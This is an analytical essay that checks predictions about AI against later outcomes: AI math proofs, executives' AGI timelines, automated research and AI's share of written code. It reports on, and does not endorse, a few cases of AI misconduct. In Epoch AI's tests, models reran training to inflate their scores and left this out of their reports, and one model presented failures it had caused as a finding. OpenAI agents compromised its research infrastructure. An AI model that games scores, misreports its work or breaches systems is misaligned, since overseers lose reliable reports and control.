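On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and researchers had been trying to find the lowest possible value ever since. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, which outside researchers later independently proved to work. With this exponent, doubling the size of the tables multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. The November paper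 proves that no method can have a lower exponent, and the exponent has been formalized in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the exponent would turn out to be 2. He was more surprised that anyone could prove a lower limit above 2.

In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with an "exotic" sphere, a space that can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes the one example that Lean checked, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, from broader results in the six papers, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

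### The odds on a Millennium Prize problem

Few people had put a probability on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The best evidence is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose median forecast for such a problem was 2050. If the chance were the same every year, that date would imply a probability of about 7 percent in the first three years and a Brier score of 0.86. Manifold's 1 percent for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025 was a good forecast, since none came by then, but a proof followed less than eleven months later. Traders did better on a broader question, giving an 80 percent chance that AI would solve an important conjecture before 2030, which scores 0.04.

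Specialists made similar mistakes about their own subjects. Gasarch predicted in 2006 that the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved by 2011, and in 2016 that it would be proved by 2026. His second forecast came true, but by January 2026 he had stopped believing it and expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in and verifying the details of his informal proofs. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

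Some of the last forecasts before the Riemann proof were better. At a dinner the evening before, someone suggested to Aaronson that the proof was still several years away, and he replied that, given the partial results, nobody should be sure of that any more. A commenter on his blog claimed to have bet a penny that the hypothesis would be resolved by the end of the following year. Armstrong and Sotala thought it was very hard to predict when the hypothesis would be proved. That was true for most of its history, but partial results in the last months before the proof gave some warning.

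### P versus NP

The most famous open problem left is whether P equals NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and P contains those that are also easy to solve. Finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other is a typical NP problem. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every possible group. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but proving it would mean ruling out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of.

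Aaronson wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Eight days later, Fortnow predicted in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he would not see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". He argues that nobody understands computation well enough to rule out every efficient algorithm. A proof would have to show that no possible neural network solves the problem efficiently, and nobody can explain why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares using language models on the problem to sending many cavemen to work on a moon landing.

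One of Aaronson's readers objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that people have already solved problems that require ruling out every possibility. Mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, which required ruling out every denser arrangement. The matrix multiplication result is a closer precedent because it rules out every faster method. Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

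He was also reacting to a result from the day before that, 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ. This is a version of P versus NP restricted to formulas built from addition and multiplication. Researchers had seen it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers. Anthropic proved that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent grows at least as fast as e raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of n, because a fixed power equals e raised to a constant times log n, where the exponent on the logarithm is only 1.

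The disagreement is largely about whether such methods can be extended to ordinary computers, which can do more with numbers than add and multiply them. One known obstacle comes from the study of imaginary computers with an oracle, a helper that instantly answers certain questions. P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so an argument that works equally well with any oracle cannot settle the original problem. Fortnow thinks the proof needs new techniques that AI will not invent on its own.

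The events of November weaken his case more than Aaronson's. A lifetime leaves decades for someone to find those techniques, and he has already underestimated AI in this field once. But Aaronson's feeling came during an extraordinary week, and two proofs about arithmetic do not show that the next step is small. Neither man gave a probability or a year, and "not far" could mean 2027 or 2035, so only a proof in the near future would clearly decide between them.

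### From proofs to other research

These results may not mean that AI will soon make discoveries of the same size in biology or economics, mainly because proofs are unusually easy to check. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of proofs, use Lean to reject the bad ones and train the model on the rest, without paying an expert to grade anything. A model in use can also work for days, using the same check to discard failed attempts before building on them. Most research has no such test. A drug trial takes years, and historians may never agree about the cause of a war. Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would prove a theorem was also about one of the easiest kinds of discovery to verify.

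Automatic checking is only part of the explanation. The Olympiad model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said it had not relied on a narrow method designed for the task. In July 2025 Litt listed likely obstacles to AI doing mathematical research, including long-term planning, consistency over long tasks, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. Automatic checking helps directly with the rewards and the data. Progress on planning and consistency could carry over to subjects without a proof checker, although a model that can test each step needs less planning and consistency.

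Mathematics also has parts that Lean cannot check. Even experts found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, according to Gasarch, though Fortnow got a better-written version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude for one. Lean also cannot check whether a problem is worth working on, which is a larger gap. Erdős, Riemann and others had already stated the problems that AI solved in 2026, and generations of mathematicians had established which ones mattered. Scientists usually have to find the question too, and tests of judgement are better evidence of that skill than proofs are. A Manifold question comes close to testing it within mathematics, with traders giving a 30 percent chance that AI will be widely recognized as having developed a new foundational theory before 2030. Such a theory would be better evidence about the rest of science than another solved conjecture, because a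 proof checker cannot determine whether a theory is worth having.

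## Company leaders' dates for general intelligence and automated science

AI company leaders have given dates for much broader events than a mathematical proof. They usually do so in interviews or essays, rarely give a probability, and often hedge with "may" or "could", which makes their predictions hard to score. In the table, "missed" means that the deadline passed without the event happening, on any ordinary reading of the prediction.

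| Speaker and date | Statement | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, January 2026 | AGI this year | End of 2026 | Open, very likely a miss |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI will "exceed the intelligence of all humans combined" | 2030 | Open |
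| Musk, August 2026 | AI able to do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | 2025 | Passed |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may "materially change the output of companies" | 2025 | Too vague |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Passed, by OpenAI's own measurements |
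| Altman, October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | About a 50 percent chance of AGI | 2030 | Open |
| Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), 2023 | A 50 percent chance of AGI | 2028 | Open |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Too vague |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Expects powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
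| Robin Li (Baidu), May 2024 | AGI is "more than 10 years away" | Not before 2034 | Open |

### Musk's successive years

Musk made his 2020 forecast in a New York Times interview, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous website that tracks such predictions. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported his April 2024 forecast. A month later, a Google product manager asked Musk when AGI would arrive, and he answered "Next year". Gizmodo (2025) described that exchange a few weeks before the deadline, when Musk was already giving 2026 as a possible date. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he expected AGI within the year.

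In April 2024, Musk justified his forecast by saying that the amount of AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, in addition to software breakthroughs. Tenfold was about right for effective compute but too high for hardware alone. He also had no estimate of how much compute AI would need to outthink a person, so he could not derive a date from the growth rate.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk has pushed the same prediction back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus says he offered both times to bet Musk a million dollars and never got a reply. The two predictions differ slightly because the newer one leaves out physical work but requires superhuman ability at everything else. Still, the predicted date moved 24 months later in the 29 months between them. Three weeks after the August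 statement, Mehta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that Musk now expected AI to outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028.

Some people would say AGI arrived in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg", presumably OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said AGI was here. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". A "jagged" model is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Those weaknesses make Musk's forecast wrong under the definition Fortune attached to it, which was human-level cognitive abilities.

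### Altman, Hassabis and Legg

Altman made his January 2025 remarks in a blog post, where he also wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Software companies were using coding agents for real work by the end of that year, so half of his forecast came true. Whether the agents "materially" changed what companies produced depends on the threshold chosen, and he had said only that they "may". He had been even vaguer in a September 2024 post, writing that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". That would be March 2030 if he meant two thousand days, or 2038 if he meant five thousand.

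Legg's forecast is the most stable. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean. The type of distribution he specified would put the median around the start of 2027. Twelve years later he gave even odds by 2028, so his median had moved by only a year or two. His most likely year, 2025, has passed without AGI, which is mild evidence against his forecast. Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with him, gives a later date, partly because he sets a higher standard. He requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities people have, including the ability to invent something like general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

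### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, and his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It could also use a computer as a remote worker would and complete tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

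Amodei wrote in an essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer, a forecast that no outcome could contradict. Five months later, Anthropic cited the essay in a submission to the White House and said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, around the earliest date Amodei had considered plausible. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. Models have since met the part of the definition about theorems, but nobody has shown one that meets the whole definition, and the period Anthropic gave ends within months. Amodei's separate prediction about code is more specific than any of these dates.

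Amodei's main forecast in the essay was that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI exists. By the end of that period, he expected doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers, and he thought the human lifespan might double to about 150 years.

Amodei argues from the history of biology that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress. Examples include mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. A few researchers make a surprisingly large share of these discoveries, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent and insight limit the rate of discovery, and that millions of AI geniuses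 could raise it at least tenfold. A tenfold increase would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei did not predict a hundredfold increase, because research needs more than intelligence. The first limit he lists is the speed of the physical world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the result of the last one. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but few new measurements to test them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. Legislation, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits add further limits, and the laws of physics set the final ones. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace slower animal experiments.

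Clinical trials are the hardest case. Amodei argues that trials take years largely because most drugs have only small effects, which researchers need many patients to detect, and that very effective drugs would get through faster. Regulators approved Covid vaccines within a year, which gives his argument some support. But suppose a treatment normally takes 12 years from idea to approval, and 7 of those are trials that AI cannot shorten. Even if discovery were instant, each treatment would still take 7 years, so the speed would less than double. AI could develop ten times as many treatments at once, but hardly any would reach patients within five years. The five-year version of the forecast therefore requires much shorter trials, unless progress means laboratory discoveries rather than cures in use.

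### OpenAI's protein designs

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which gives evidence that general-purpose models can do some of this laboratory work. It describes models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that biologists usually give to specialized AI. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them, which is how drugs often work.

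*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* ("OpenAI says GPT-6 can design protein structures independently, but its experimental success rate still trails specialized models"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory bound their target (10.9 percent), with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model, had reported a success rate of 19 percent. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the gap could be due partly to the choice of targets. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialized models, which supplied the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and chose which designs to test.

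The models did better on an easier task. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. They also redesigned parts of five antibodies already used as treatments, and 179 of the 272 versions still bound to their targets.

This is modest evidence for Amodei's forecast. A model without special training in biology came within a factor of two of a tool that experts built for the purpose, which supports his picture of one system working across many fields. But the specialized tool already existed, and binding is one of the fastest properties to test. A protein that binds may still be toxic or do nothing useful in a patient, and finding out takes the slow experiments on his list.

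### The automated research intern

*Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reports that Altman announced OpenAI's research goals in an October 2025 livestream. In a post on X, he called them internal goals, said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and said the company "may totally fail". The goals were therefore targets rather than forecasts, though a company that publicly names a month presumably thinks it has a reasonable chance of meeting the date.

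OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its first goal, an AI research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not mention the number of chips. Most of the evidence is about how much OpenAI's staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

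Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described that last figure as three days of research output, but it counts only how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that it shows how much work researchers hand over, not how many of them the agents could replace. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That is compatible with "under human direction", but those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition.

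Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published its own assessment. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the assessment was wrong. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge the ideas, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, but an intern's job does not include those tasks. OpenAI probably met the goal as it defined it, though no outsider has confirmed this.

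### Two tests by Epoch AI

Epoch AI has run a harder test of automated research, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of training a language model, then compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the paper's improvement. Its method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye credited it with 15 percent after adjusting for that. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

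Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would look like progress, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's omitted them. A supervisor would have to check everything such a researcher produced, which would use up much of the time saved.

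These failures don't refute OpenAI's September announcement, because inventing a technique is closer to the 2028 goal than to an intern's work. A follow-up comes closer to refuting it, because reproducing a known method is a well-defined task. The newer GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorized the paper, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's full text in a separate trial, but neither model matched the published result. However, matching the original score is a strict standard even for people, and only one of the two models was OpenAI's.

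The other test used Epoch AI's own office work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but a task is ready to automate only when a model meets all of them. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the length limit for answers so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

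The November round had newer models, but Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

The count of zero makes the models look worse than they are. Epoch AI had removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If researchers drop each task once a model passes it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The average score from October is more informative, but Hong and colleagues caution that a model that meets 65 percent of the requirements is not necessarily 65 percent of the way to automation, since it may have met the easier ones. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as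 coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that require judgement, which a "legitimate AI researcher" would need more than an intern does.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards that researcher, but safety concerns may delay it. In July the company found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns to become common. If OpenAI slows down and misses its March 2028 date, the miss will be weak evidence about what was technically possible.

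### Incentives and inside knowledge

An executive who says that AGI is near makes the company sound more valuable. Bellan reports that OpenAI announced its research goals on the day it finalized a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. Short timelines also attract staff and give governments a reason to listen. Executives face few consequences for being wrong, and newspapers still print Musk's new dates after he has missed earlier ones.

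Incentives cannot explain all the dates, however. Legg held his view before he had a company to promote. Li runs a company that sells AI, yet he said AGI was more than ten years away. Hassabis and Amodei have similar reasons to impress investors, but their dates are several years apart. Optimists are probably more likely to start AI companies, just as they are more likely to become AI researchers, and their sincere forecasts can still be too early.

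Defenders of these forecasts usually point out that company leaders see models the public has not seen, and protein design results suggest how much that access can matter. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required shape, 43.7 percent of the designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements. The rate was 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, a specialized model, and slightly lower for GPT-6.2. Someone inside the company therefore knew that its general model had overtaken the specialized one on this test, while a customer using GPT-6.2 would have concluded that the specialized model was still ahead.

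Leaders' inside knowledge should help most with near dates, because an unreleased model shows what the public will probably have in a few months, while forecasts for 2028 or 2030 depend on models that do not exist yet. Altman's intern goal, set eleven months ahead, fits that pattern, although OpenAI judged the result itself. Musk's forecast for 2025 does not fit, because he was running an AI company when he made it 20 months ahead and was still wrong.

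## The prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code, and what happened to developers' work

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI may be writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the main design decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that week that this could kill thousands of jobs. One of its captions omitted his "may" and quoted him as saying that AI would write all code within a year.

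### What was true at each deadline

The first deadline fell between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was almost certainly wrong both times. Six months after the prediction, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found no such change across the industry. At twelve months, *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* could cite only older company figures, about 25 percent at Google in late 2024 and 30 percent at Microsoft in mid-2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code produced about 4 percent of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, though Claude Code is only one of many such tools.

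A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and the next month he told the businessman Marc Benioff that his prediction was "absolutely true" there. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* drew on conversations with Anthropic employees and put the share at about 50 percent of merged lines (those accepted into a codebase that colleagues use). A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Redwood Research suggests reading the forecast as roughly a 65 percent chance by the six-month mark, which would give it a Brier score of 0.42.

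AI's share of the code written at Anthropic probably passed 90 percent in early 2026. According to company figures reported by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, merged code per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI's share in those quarters was 60, 83 and 88 percent if people still wrote as much code by hand as before, and 80, 91 and 94 percent if they wrote half as much. In July, Kwa wrote that people now wrote very little code by hand.

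Some other companies have since reached roughly the predicted share. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software firm that gave its developers unlimited AI tools. The share of its pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent by April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. Elsewhere the share is unclear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable use of AI in 17 percent of recent pull requests to open-source AI projects, but many developers leave no trace of the tools they use.

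### Why share of code is a poor measure

Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code. That is plausible. For example, a programmer might spend half of a 100-hour project writing code and the other half planning, testing and talking to colleagues. If AI instantly does nine-tenths of the writing, and its code needs no checking, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the programmer is 1.8 times as fast. One reader of the post expected at least a fourfold gain, but that would require writing code to take up at least five-sixths of the job, or AI to help with the rest of it too.

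The share can also rise without saving anyone any time. If a programmer keeps writing 1,000 lines a month by hand, and AI adds 9,000 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would have written otherwise, AI's share is 90 percent and the programmer is no faster. The figure also depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research thought that Anthropic's share in autumn 2025 was closer to 90 than to 50 percent if one included single-use scripts. To learn how much work AI saves, researchers have to compare similar work done with and without it.

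### METR's randomized trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks in all, averaging two hours each.

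Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or pull requests, which can go up when code is wordier or developers split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before the coin flip and measured how long they took. They also collected forecasts, including some from outside experts who had read a detailed description of the study.

| Source | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
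|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2 to 39 percent more time, so there is decent evidence of a slowdown, but its size is uncertain. All three groups of forecasters had wrongly predicted that AI would save time. They overestimated how much AI would help with ordinary work, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

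Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. The developers knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were old and large, with an average of 1.1 million lines. AI lacked the context of unwritten conventions that the developers had learned over the years. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Finally, they were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing.

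Most of these causes are weaker in a small new project, and better models could remove some of them, as Becker and colleagues noted at the time. The trial is good evidence about experts working on mature code in early 2025, but it provides little evidence about anyone else.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In the February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18 percent (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers' time by 4 percent (15 percent less to 9 percent more). The estimate for the original developers had changed from a 19 percent slowdown in the first trial to an 18 percent saving, although the two intervals overlap. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming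 with AI, nevertheless describes their result as essentially unchanged.

METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Paying developers $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made these problems worse. The recorded times had also become unreliable, because developers would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited.

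METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The uncorrected speedup across both groups was about 6 percent, and assumptions that deliberately favoured AI raised it to about 20 percent. That is far from a doubling, though no correction can recover data on developers who never joined the experiment.

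The refusals show that developers value AI highly. They are weaker evidence that it saves time, since the developers in the first trial also believed it was helping them. Becker and colleagues noted that some found working with AI took less effort, which could be reason enough to keep using it.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code seems hard to reconcile with a 20 percent speedup. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, from July 2026, Kwa asks how much more research the company's staff must be producing if they produce eight times as much code. He treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

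output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code increases by a factor M and other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output increases by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Cobb-Douglas assumes a fixed degree to which extra code can make up for a lack of other work, so Kwa also tried a more general formula in which a parameter, σ, sets that degree. When σ is low, more of one kind of work is nearly useless without more of the other, and when it is high, either kind can largely replace the other. For each value of σ, he calculated how much more productive each hour of coding must have become to produce eight times as much code.

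| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding now | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56-fold |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so only an enormous speedup could have produced eight times as much code. That speedup frees up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough to produce that much code. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of output is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M. This is zero when M is e², about 7.4, which happens to be close to the eightfold increase in code.

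The result is much more sensitive to Kwa's other assumptions. He set β at 0.5 throughout because that was roughly the middle of the answers he got when he asked people. Under Cobb-Douglas, a β of one third gives exactly a doubling, and anything lower gives less. He also assumed that AI does not help with other work, so his estimate is too low if it does. A 1.3-fold speedup there would raise the estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

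The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a line of code is worth as much as before. Kwa lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the middle value, 1.83, reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordier code inflates the eightfold figure by more than about twofold, because most of Anthropic's increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. He also lists things his METR colleagues have made with AI that they would not have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

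His central estimate is a 2.5-fold increase, though others at METR disagree. The estimate seems reasonable as a guess, but a β of 0.35 and a modest allowance for wordier code would bring it below 2, even without changing σ.

In April 2026 Anthropic described the speedup of its overall AI progress as "well short of" a doubling. Kwa's estimate can be consistent with this because he estimated labor uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the researchers' own work, and overall progress also depends on their computing power. He cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that raises labor uplift to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a labor uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress 1.77 times as fast, and making it twice as fast would take a labor uplift of about 3.5.

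### From code to finished products

Unlike Kwa, He and colleagues had records of individual developers from before and after they began using AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's monthly output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

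Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the main estimate, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase and company-wide trends account for the rest. Developers produced about 12 percent more when they first adopted AI, and their output rose further as they used it more. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI was least useful on mature code.

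This was the company where AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests. The gain of 1.46 is well below the 1.8 in the idealized calculation above, partly because people still had to check what AI wrote. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. By the end, AI reviewed 84 percent.

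The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality. But a reversal happens only when someone notices a serious problem and chooses to undo the change. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers at many companies, whose review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster than their output by May 2026. AI reviewers may not help much. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used them found it no easier to keep up with the volume of code.

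Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Counting releases may understate the gain, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to. Downloads depend on how much software people want, which AI coding tools do not change.

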